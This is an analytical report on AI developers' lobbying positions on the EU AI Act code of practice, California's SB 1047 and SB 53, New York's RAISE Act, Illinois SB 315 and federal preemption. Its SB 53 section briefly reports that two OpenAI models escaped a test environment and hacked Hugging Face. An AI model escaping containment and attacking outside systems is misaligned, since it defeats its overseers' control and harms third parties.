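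The German register contains much less about OpenAI. The company's entry, *Wettbewerbsfähige Umsetzung des EU AI Acts in Deutschland* (2026), lists no papers, and its stated aim of establishing innovative and competitive AI regulation in Germany and Europe is one that almost any company could support.

### Which duties changed

The first draft named six systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. In the second draft, the experts split risks into two groups: those that providers had to identify and reduce, and "additional risks for consideration". Companies could now try to weaken a duty by asking for a risk to be moved to the second group instead of deleted.

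The table covers four subjects across the later versions. The information on most of the changes between the second and third drafts comes from Corporate Europe Observatory.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and similar risks, loss of human oversight | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Optional, unless foreseeable and specific to the model's advanced capabilities | Not a named compulsory risk, but providers must look for risks to fundamental rights |
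| Datasets obtained from others | Copyright due diligence | Reasonable efforts to get adequate information | No separate measure |
| Output that infringes copyright | Ban on infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards, and a ban in the terms of use |

The change on discrimination is the best evidence of influence in the record. Google and Microsoft made an unusually specific request, and the next draft included what they asked for. The resemblance between OpenAI's 2022 paper and the Act is weaker evidence because it rests on a common legal word.

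The experts may also have found the legal argument convincing. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one. But the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination when it discusses systemic risks. Seven members of the Parliament who had worked on the Act protested that assessing some risks to rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", as Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports.

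Twelve digital associations called the third draft of the code an "encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The US government had also written to the Commission opposing the code. The Commission missed the 2 May deadline for the final version amid what Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* calls an intense lobbying campaign by the digital giants.

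The code the Commission published on 10 July was stricter in places than the third draft. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, complained that the experts had tightened the duty of "open-ended risk identification", which makes providers of very capable models search continually for risks beyond the named ones. The final text supports this complaint. It requires providers to consider risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole before deciding which ones their model poses.

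The result on copyright was mixed. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) counts five copyright measures in the final code, including one on respecting website owners' refusal to let their content be used. The drafters dropped the measure on datasets obtained from others, which suited the companies, but made the wording on infringing output firmer again.

Outside evaluation is the clearest case of a duty that survived. In 2023, Microsoft asked governments to remove independent experts from the Act, and the adopted Act does not require them. The experts who drafted the code restored the safeguard by requiring independent evaluators for the most capable models, and the requirement remained despite Google's objection in February. It has two substantial exceptions. Providers do not need independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they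 have searched and found nobody qualified.

The investigation's finding that companies "weakened the rules around advanced AI" therefore describes the third draft better than the final code. The investigation was published in April, before the final code came out in July. Its finding was right about discrimination and about datasets obtained from others, but not every duty changed in the companies' favor.

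### What a signature shows

The Commission and the member states' AI Board approved the code in August 2025, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. *Europe's New AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already committed to signing. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and Kaplan said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Kroet (2025).

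Signing the code of practice is poor evidence that a company wants binding rules, because the AI Act binds signatories and non-signatories alike. Companies that refuse to sign have to show compliance by other means and may face more scrutiny, as ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* explains. A signature therefore shows that the company expected the code to be the cheaper or safer way to comply with the same law.

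Google, Microsoft and Meta all argued that drafts of the code went beyond the AI Act. Google and Microsoft then signed the code and Meta refused, so whether a company signed is a poor guide to what it had lobbied for.

When Google announced on 30 July that it would sign the code, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals", according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. He remained concerned about departures from copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets, as Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025) also reports. Most of these complaints were in the February paper too, but Google seems to have decided that they no longer justified refusing to sign.

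The company may never have been close to refusing to sign. The largest providers knew that the Commission needed their signatures. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without them, so officials wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign." *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that the Commission gave a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the drafting, and it also treats refusal to sign as a form of pressure. Such pressure resembles one of Broockman's reasons for misstating a preference, which is to withhold support from an acceptable text in the hope of further concessions. The company's decision to sign in July doesn't show whether it had been bluffing or was won over by the final text, since it would have signed in either case.

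Mistral is an even clearer example of how a company can sign the code while opposing the law behind it. In early July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in implementing the AI Act. The same month, Mistral said it would sign the code.

Meta's refusal to sign is more informative because the company accepted the prospect of closer scrutiny when it could have signed and complained, as Google did. This suggests that Meta's objections to the code were more than a bargaining position, though it doesn't show that Meta intended to break the Act. On 5 September, Meta sent Germany's economy ministry a paper on the subject. The register entry, *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2026), describes a request to revise the code, the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models and its transparency templates. A company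 that hasn't signed the code still has an interest in its wording, since officials are likely to compare any other means of compliance with it.

xAI's partial signature is the most informative of all, because it separates the subjects. The company accepted the chapter with the heaviest duties for advanced models and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright, arguing that the copyright provisions overreached. This suggests that copyright troubled xAI more than safety testing did. It fits the account of a non-profit representative who told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright."

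OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon are harder to assess. All three were on the list for the provider workshops, but the investigation quotes no lobby papers from them. They may have signed because they were enthusiastic about the code, because their lobbying had succeeded, or because they had no strong objection to begin with.

It would be more revealing to know whether signatories wanted the code to become law. The 2024 Act lets the Commission give a code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, a binding decision that fills in the detail of a law. In 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission how it would decide whether to do this. A company that publicly supported general validity would be asking for its own voluntary commitments to apply to everyone, including non-signatories such as Meta.

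### The Digital Omnibus

Some companies wanted to change the Act itself. PYMNTS's *Meta Rejects European Commission’s AI Code of Practice, Citing ‘Overreach’* reports that 46 leaders of large European companies asked in July 2025 for the two-year pause that Mensch supported, and that Kaplan said Meta shared their concerns. Meta had already begun asking for a pause directly. Lobbyregister's *Facebook Germany GmbH* (2026) lists papers on the subject that the company sent to German ministries and members of the Bundestag from May 2025 to March 2026. Meta also wanted the enforcement process extended and the AI Act simplified.

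On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the AI amendments had their own, faster timetable because duties for many high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that date.

The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery, it moved the date to 2 August 2028. But it also tightened the Act by banning AI apps that create fake nude images of people.

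The postponement does not apply to general-purpose models. Their providers' duties, set out in Articles 53 to 55, had applied since August 2025, and the Commission's proposal did not change them. However, the proposal would make the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems, including ChatGPT, whose provider also built the underlying model.

Enforcement of the model rules began on schedule on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, test models, require changes and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. That gives Meta more time for Llama 4, which it released in April 2025, but not for newer models.

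Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) compared the Commission's proposals article by article with the lobbying positions of large technology companies and their associations. They concluded that the companies had shaped the package, with help from the Trump administration and the European far right. But some important requests failed. The business leaders asked for a two-year delay and got 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 for products. Meta asked for a pause in the whole Act, but the duties on its models stayed in force.

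There was also an ordinary administrative reason for delay, which was that the technical standards companies were supposed to use to meet the high-risk duties were late. A German industry paper, *Simplifying the EU’s Digital Rulebook*, made this argument when it asked for at least 24 more months. Even a company that strongly supported the Act might have wanted to see the standards first. Late standards are a poor argument for pausing the model rules, though, because the code already existed to explain those.

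The same paper asked for changes to the code's thresholds for systemic risk. Revising the code alone would not have achieved much, because the Act itself presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than a set amount of computation. But the request shows that lobbying over the model rules continued after the largest American developers signed the code.

### Counting cases of capture

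A single code can't show how common any of this is. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), tried to find out by coding news articles. Their study, in Trinity College Dublin's repository, classifies 27 mechanisms that can enable capture into five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and private meetings
- conflicting involvement, such as officials moving to jobs in industry
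- market influence, such as setting standards through a consortium
- elusion of law, such as disregarding or misinterpreting it
- influence on public debate and knowledge, such as funding research or exaggerating what a technology can do

The team applied this list to 25 articles drawn at random from 100 that its experts had collected, and to 75 Reuters articles selected from 24,629 search results. The Reuters articles came from three periods around major AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. Two people coded each article separately and settled their disagreements by discussion. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms. Outside the category on public debate, the most common were disregarding existing laws, at 17%, and misinterpreting them, at 14%. The most frequent justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation, which was also the companies' complaint about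 the code.

The results depend heavily on which articles the team read. They coded lobbying in 40% of the first set (about 10 of 25 articles) but only 3% of the second (about two of 75). Neither figure shows how common lobbying was, because experts had collected the first set for its relevance to capture, and the second came from Reuters coverage of a summit, which mostly reports what ministers and executives announce.

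The coding was also difficult. Before discussion, the two coders had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and shared none for 35. Discussion can correct oversights, and the team dropped labels they could not agree on, but another team might well have reached different totals.

Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. The 249 instances are reports of conduct that might lead to capture, not cases in which it happened. They define lobbying as communication intended to influence decisions or create favourable positions. That would also cover a company asking for a stricter law, so Anthropic's support for SB 53 could count.

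They also cite a claim that the code's drafters diluted it "at each stage until protections for human rights were made optional". The claim fits the third draft, but the final code restored part of the duty.

Of the study's mechanisms, "ethics washing" is the closest to a gap between a company's statements and its lobbying. The study defines it as posing as a guardian of ethics, transparency or safety without meaningful action. To apply that label fairly, a coder would need to know what the company had asked officials for. News articles seldom include this, but Google's papers in the German register do.

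## Letters and registered positions on named bills

On 21 August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote to California officials about SB 1047, the state's AI safety bill. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The companies' federal lobbying reports could not have shown this disagreement, because they do not cover state bills.

In a signed letter on a bill, a company takes a side on a specific rule and often lists the changes it wants, so the letter is better evidence of its position than a speech or a lobbying budget. Anyone can compare the requested changes with the text of the bill.

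A *registered position* shows which side a person or organization took on a bill, but not why. In California, companies and campaigners write to the committee considering a bill, and its staff list them by side in a published analysis. People can also speak at the hearing. At one hearing on SB 1047, the chair invited supporters and opponents to give their "name, affiliation, and position for the record", according to a CalMatters transcript.

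Some positions are conditional on changes to the bill. "Support if amended" means that a company would support the bill with those changes, and "oppose unless amended" means that it would drop its opposition. A company taking either position does not support the current text, so the list of amendments matters more than the label.

### The bills and the companies' positions

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers had to adopt a safety and security protocol, undergo audits and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state Senate passed the final version 29 to 9 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

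SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also makes all frontier developers report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Mintz, 2025).

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 53, the bill required a safety framework, but it gave developers only 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, including a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation.

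Illinois SB 315 resembles both laws and adds annual independent audits, which no other state requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The audits start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

Congress has repeatedly considered preempting state AI laws. In 2025 Republicans put a ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill, and the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. An attempt to add a ten-year ban to the annual defence bill also failed, The New Republic reports. President Trump then signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a national framework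 and preempt state laws, according to the legal group WLF (2026).

The table gives positions that companies or their leaders took in their own names, except where it mentions lobbyists.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked that other frameworks count as compliance, then in 2026 asked for stricter rules | Welcomed after signing | Supported | Supported in 2025 |
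| Anthropic | Support if amended, then cautiously favourable | Supported | Executive criticised it, company welcomed it after signing | Supported | Opposed in 2025 without a federal replacement |
| Google | Oppose unless amended | None known | None known | None known | Supported in 2025 |
| Meta | Significant concerns | Mild praise after it passed the legislature | None known | None known | Supported in 2025 |
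| Microsoft | None known | None known | None known | None known | Lobbyists reportedly supported the 2025 ban |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | None known | None known | None known | None known |

These entries vary in strength. Meta sent Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, a five-page letter objecting to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Musk only posted on X that California should "probably" pass the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the RAISE Act when their support could no longer affect whether it became law.

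Trade associations that represent Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed several of these bills, so the companies' many empty cells do not show neutrality. The table leaves out the associations' letters because a member may disagree with its association. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, treats trade association letters about the RAISE Act as Meta's own opposition.

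### OpenAI's letter against SB 1047

In the letter from OpenAI (2024), chief strategy officer Jason Kwon told Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models. He argued that the use of AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons is a national security matter that federal agencies have the expertise to handle. He also warned that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California, and cited objections from Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress.

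Kwon did not ask for any amendments. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener's claim is nearly right, because Kwon objected to putting the state's attorney general and a new state board in charge, but not to what developers would have to do. The letter therefore rejects the bill more completely than a list of faults would have, since no redraft that kept the state in charge would have met its main objection.

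Second-hand summaries of the letter can mislead. The Future of Life Institute describes OpenAI as arguing that third-party evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation, but Kwon's letter mentions neither.

Opposing a state bill did not contradict Altman's Senate testimony of 2023, because he had asked for a federal licensing agency. It is more revealing to look at the federal bills that Kwon said OpenAI supported:

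- the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that evaluated models
- the CREATE AI Act, which would widen access to resources for AI research
- the NSF AI Education Act, which would train workers and teach students about AI

Kwon gave the first as an example of bills "to regulate frontier AI models". But as he described them, none of the three would have imposed a duty on OpenAI. He also mentioned the company's support for President Biden's 2023 executive order. That order did require developers to report on their largest training runs, but Kwon wrote only about voluntary commitments.

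### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic (2024) sent its first letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. The company headed the letter "support if amended" and wrote that it did not support the bill in its current form. It agreed that frontier developers should have a safety plan, be honest about it and have an incentive to make it work, which it called the "safety core".

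Anthropic's main objection was to *pre-harm enforcement*, the state's power to sue a developer for inadequate precautions before anything went wrong. The company argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy, then found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

The company proposed a system based on deterrence. Developers would have to publish a safety plan, but they could choose its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

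The committee amended the bill in mid-August. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested.

| Anthropic's request in July | Amended bill in August |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before any harm | Much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state agency | Abolished, with some powers moved to an existing agency |
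| Make the quality of a safety plan relevant to liability | Adopted |
| Remove criminal penalties for false statements | Civil penalties instead |
| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost | $10 million threshold |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Not adopted |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Not adopted |
| Remove customer checks for cloud providers | Not adopted |

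The amendments also changed developers' basic duty from giving "reasonable assurance" that their model posed no significant risk of causing a catastrophe to taking "reasonable care" to prevent one, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*. Consumer Watchdog also wrote that the attorney general could now seek court orders only after an event. But Anthropic complained that this power still applied before any harm, and it had little reason to exaggerate the power while telling Newsom that the bill had improved.

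Anthropic's July amendments would have kept the duty to publish a plan and strengthened liability, but they would have removed the state's power to decide whether a plan was good enough. That power is the most important part of the bill for anyone who doubts that companies will set themselves high standards. Whether the amendments would have fixed the bill or made it ineffective therefore depends on what the bill was for.

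Some of Anthropic's requests mainly suited the company. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that legislators expanded the whistleblower protections after a committee's recommendation in June, which followed a letter from workers at OpenAI and Google. A month later, Anthropic asked to limit the protections to employees who reported false statements about a safety plan or failures to follow it. It argued that the existing wording could expose trade secrets for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk.

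In July Anthropic promised to support the bill only if it got all its amendments. It got about half and still thought the bill was probably worth having. This fits Broockman's point that an actor may withhold support from an acceptable bill to win concessions, though the amendments may also have been what made the bill acceptable to Anthropic.

The August letter was not a full endorsement either. Anthropic wrote that it was "not certain" of its assessment, and it did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. The letter did answer OpenAI's main argument, agreeing that federal regulation might be best in theory but doubting that Congress would act in time.

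### SB 53 and OpenAI's change of position

Anthropic supported SB 53 much more directly, writing that "we encourage the California Legislature to pass SB 53." The analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists Anthropic as a supporter and lists no other large AI developer on either side. The nine registered opponents were all business or industry groups.

The bill was close to what Anthropic had proposed in July 2024. Under it, developers write their own frameworks, the state can fine them for not publishing or following one, and they usually have 15 days to report incidents. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, a change Anthropic had asked for in 2024. The bill also followed recommendations from a group of experts that Newsom had convened after his veto, so the resemblance does not show that Anthropic shaped it.

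SB 53 lacks the stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes, that Anthropic had called essential in its letter to Newsom. Anthropic had written that transparency alone might let companies adopt "very weak safety and security practices". SB 53 can punish a company for breaking its own framework, but it doesn't require the company to strengthen a weak one. Anthropic may have settled for a bill that could pass.

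Legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030. Anthropic's letter of support described features of this amended version, so it does not show whether the company would have accepted the audits. A registered position applies to one version of a bill and can soon be out of date. The committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

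OpenAI's position on SB 53 is harder to establish. Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, while the bill was pending, but did not name it (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025). He asked California to treat developers as compliant with the state's requirements if they signed the EU code of practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

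OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU code, and it had already agreed to work with a federal centre on evaluating its models. Under Lehane's proposal, either commitment would have satisfied California, and OpenAI could have complied without doing anything new. The EU code had a binding law behind it, but the federal agreement was voluntary, so a voluntary commitment could have replaced a binding rule.

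Observers have recorded this letter differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) lists OpenAI as having "no public stance" on SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in the Fortune article *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the company had lobbied against the bill. Both descriptions are defensible, since Lehane named no bill but asked for an exemption that would have removed most of SB 53's effect on OpenAI. Recording the request is more accurate than labeling the company "neutral" or "opposed".

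The legislature included a stricter version of Lehane's idea in SB 53. The bill lets a state agency accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's requirements, but only if the federal document is at least as strict.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and the monitoring of models during training and evaluation. A month earlier, two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

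OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law requiring such safeguards would burden OpenAI less than competitors that had not started adding them, because it had already incurred some of that cost. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this could protect established developers from competition, though the safeguards might also be needed. Small companies would be largely unaffected unless the new requirements applied below SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million.

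OpenAI then supported several California bills. On 28 August OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom that it "strongly supports" SB 1119, on children's safety with companion chatbots. By 9 September it had also endorsed bills on independent risk assessments (SB 813), standards for AI auditors (AB 1405) and AI-assisted biological threats (AB 1864), according to Nair of the news site Forkast. In 2024 Kwon had said that the federal government should handle biological threats, so OpenAI's support for AB 1864 was a change in its lobbying position.

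### Federal rules instead of state rules

OpenAI, Google and Meta have argued that a single federal framework would be better than many state laws. This is a respectable position, since fifty sets of rules could be expensive to follow without making anyone safer, and the federal government knows more about weapons and national security than the states do. But a company that opposes state duties on these grounds should be willing to support federal ones.

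The companies had a chance to propose federal safety duties in early 2025, when the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google and Meta all used their submissions to support preemption or warn against fragmented state rules. Google wanted federal leadership on copyright, export controls and development standards. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would give companies relief from state laws. None of the three is known to have proposed a federal safety duty comparable to those in SB 53.

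Anthropic's submission focused on export controls, security and the government's capacity to test models, and was not a call for binding safety rules either.

The proposed ban on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill was a clearer test, because it would have blocked state regulation without replacing it with federal safety duties. Anthropic lobbied against the ban, while lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta reportedly urged senators to pass it. OpenAI also supported preemption of state laws that year. In a post presenting Lehane's letter, OpenAI (2025) complained of about 1,000 state bills and called for "clear national standards", but the federal route to compliance in the letter was a voluntary agreement.

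In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal evaluation programme before releasing their models. A company that mainly wanted federal safety rules could have endorsed it or suggested amendments, even if the bill had little chance of passing.

In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's argument for federal rules was mostly an argument against state rules. Its support for state bills in 2026 makes it less likely that the company opposes binding rules in general, but the text of the federal rules it argued for is still missing.

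Anthropic's claim to want federal regulation is stronger. It supported a state law while waiting for Congress and opposed preempting state laws without a replacement. Amodei's second essay on pacing also outlines a federal law with audits and other duties.

The Great American AI Act should make the companies' positions easier to compare, because it combines preemption of state laws with federal rules. The amendments they ask for will be the most useful evidence. A company that mainly wants relief from state laws will try to keep the preemption and weaken the rest of the bill, including the duties on developers that a company wanting strong national rules has reason to defend.

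### Illinois and liability

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois SB 315 as it went through the legislature, according to the Daily Herald. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. This support is more informative than Anthropic's support for SB 53, because under SB 315 outside auditors will check whether companies keep their promises.

WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* cites experts who said the law would be the country's leading check on major AI companies. But a company with a weak framework could pass its audit, because the auditors will judge it against its own published framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains.

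OpenAI reportedly also supported another Illinois bill, which would have let developers avoid liability if their models caused catastrophic harm. A press report is weaker evidence than a signed letter because it may not show which version of the bill the company supported or whether it asked for changes. In Illinois, *witness slips* can provide further evidence. People can file them before a committee hearing to name the organisation they represent and say whether they support the bill, oppose it or take no position.

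If the report is accurate, what it describes does not contradict OpenAI's support for SB 315, because a company can plan for the cost of an annual audit, but a lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt it. The liability bill would still be nearly the opposite of Anthropic's 2024 proposal that developers share liability if a poor safety plan contributed to a disaster. Researchers should therefore record positions on audits and liability separately, even when both concern frontier AI in the same state.

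### States that make lobbyists take a side

Colorado, Iowa and Massachusetts require lobbyists to declare their client's position on the bills they work on, such as support, oppose or neutral. Federal lobbying reports leave this information optional. The state records also cover companies that never publish a letter.

Political scientists led by Galen Hall used state lobbying records and legislative testimony to build CHORUS, a dataset of interest groups' positions on state bills. Researchers can use it to compare one organisation's positions across many bills and see which other groups usually took the same side. A company that praises regulation but regularly sides with groups that oppose it would be easier to identify this way than by reading its letters one at a time.

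The declarations usually contain no reasons or proposed amendments, so two companies with very different objections can look the same. Options such as "monitoring" or "undecided" let a lobbyist comply without taking a side. California and Illinois, two of the states with the most important frontier AI bills, largely let companies choose whether to register a position. The mandatory records are more useful for other AI rules, such as Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by automated systems.

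### Comments to federal agencies

Companies also state positions in public comments when federal agencies propose rules or ask for information. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the evidence cited in these comments. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 AI-related dockets (agency files on each proposal or request) and kept 2,664 after excluding comments shorter than two pages, near-duplicates and supplementary attachments. They used a language model to extract the citations and classified each source as research, law, a government resource or a website.

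Businesses cited fewer sources than any other group except individuals. Comments from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

Tran and colleagues found that about half of the business comments cited the company's own material, but the difference from other groups was not statistically reliable. They had expected businesses to cite their own material more than others did, based on earlier work on public health. Thirty-eight organisations, including universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55% of all self-citations.

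The team concludes that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that industry overwhelms regulators with technical information. That is reasonable for the comments they studied. Their description of businesses as "issue advocates", who introduce evidence that narrows the options, is less well supported. They did not record which policies a comment supported or how it used its sources. A company might cite few published studies because it relies on its own experience, and the team may have excluded some of the company's evidence by removing attachments. The "business" category also includes every kind of company that commented, not just AI developers.

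The same comments could show more about companies' positions if researchers recorded which rule each developer discussed, whether it wanted that rule to be binding, and what changes it asked for. The collection probably includes the AI Action Plan submissions, since the team downloaded comments from the federal programme that published them.

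## Trade associations and election spending

Google, Meta and Microsoft are not known to have taken a public position of their own on New York's RAISE Act, but trade associations with ties to all three campaigned against it in 2025. An association's staff usually write its letters and an officer signs them, so member companies don't have to sign them.

### The campaign against the RAISE Act

In May 2025, eight organisations, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), NetChoice and the Business Software Alliance, sent a joint letter to leaders of the New York legislature, which was still considering the bill. In the letter, which appears in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, they objected to annual independent audits and to making developers liable when other people misused their models. They wanted the state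 to encourage best practices, enforce existing laws and regulate specific misuses of AI, which would have left model developers with few new duties.

The AI Alliance (2025), a group that promotes open-source AI, wrote to the leaders of both chambers on 10 June. It called the duties on developers "unworkable" because a developer who lets anyone download a model cannot control what people do with it. It also objected to selecting models by the amount of computation used to train them, which it considered a poor measure of risk.

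The legislature passed the bill within days. On 17 June CCIA (2025) urged Governor Hochul to veto it, again mainly because of liability. A day later Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology sector, complained that compliance would heavily burden companies, "especially startups and smaller companies". Its statement did not mention a veto, though the Future of Life Institute reports that Tech:NYC asked for one.

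The complaint about startups was weak. The bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for training, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, and few startups spend close to that much. The AI Alliance argued more convincingly that small companies would suffer if large developers stopped releasing open models in New York.

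The associations' allies also bought advertisements. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in the state and spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements. The AI Alliance began advertising on 23 November. It probably spent between $17,000 and $25,000, according to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025).

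Hochul agreed to sign a much weaker version of the bill. It dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it covered only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, told the San Francisco Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists, and that Hochul's office had insisted on following California. Tech:NYC's president, Julie Samuels, reportedly helped Hochul raise campaign donations in San Francisco.

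This is reasonable evidence that industry lobbying mattered, but not that the associations' letters did. Legislators received 79 letters about the original bill, and 73 supported it. Hochul also had a milder text available to copy, California's SB 53. Tech:NYC thanked her after the signing.

### Who belonged to the three groups

| Group | Known links to large AI developers | Strength of the link |
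|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance | Meta launched it with IBM in 2023 | Strong for Meta |
| Tech:NYC | Google, Meta and Microsoft executives on a board of about 70 | Moderate |
| CCIA | Google and Meta are members | Weak without evidence of a larger role |

OpenAI and Anthropic are absent from this table. Neither has an executive on Tech:NYC's board, and Field does not name either among the AI Alliance's members. One board member is a partner at Thrive Capital, an investor in OpenAI, but this is poor evidence of what OpenAI wanted. TechNet's *Member Announcements* records that both developers have joined TechNet, a different association that did not sign the May letter.

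No member of the three groups is known to have dissented in public. The AI Alliance also includes universities, among them Cornell, Carnegie Mellon and New York University. Field asked several of them whether they knew they were part of a campaign against the bill, and none commented before publication. They may well have joined for the research and never seen the letter.

Google and Meta are less likely to have missed their associations' opposition to the RAISE Act. Both companies lobbied New York directly and concentrated their spending on bills like it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The spending doesn't show which side either company took, but it does mean that both had people following the bill while their associations opposed it.

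### When to attribute a position to a member

The Future of Life Institute treats much of the same evidence differently for Meta and Google. It writes that Meta opposed the RAISE Act "through multiple affiliated groups", but for Google it writes only that groups with ties to Google DeepMind opposed the bill. CCIA and Tech:NYC appear in both entries, but the AI Alliance appears only in Meta's, which justifies some of the difference.

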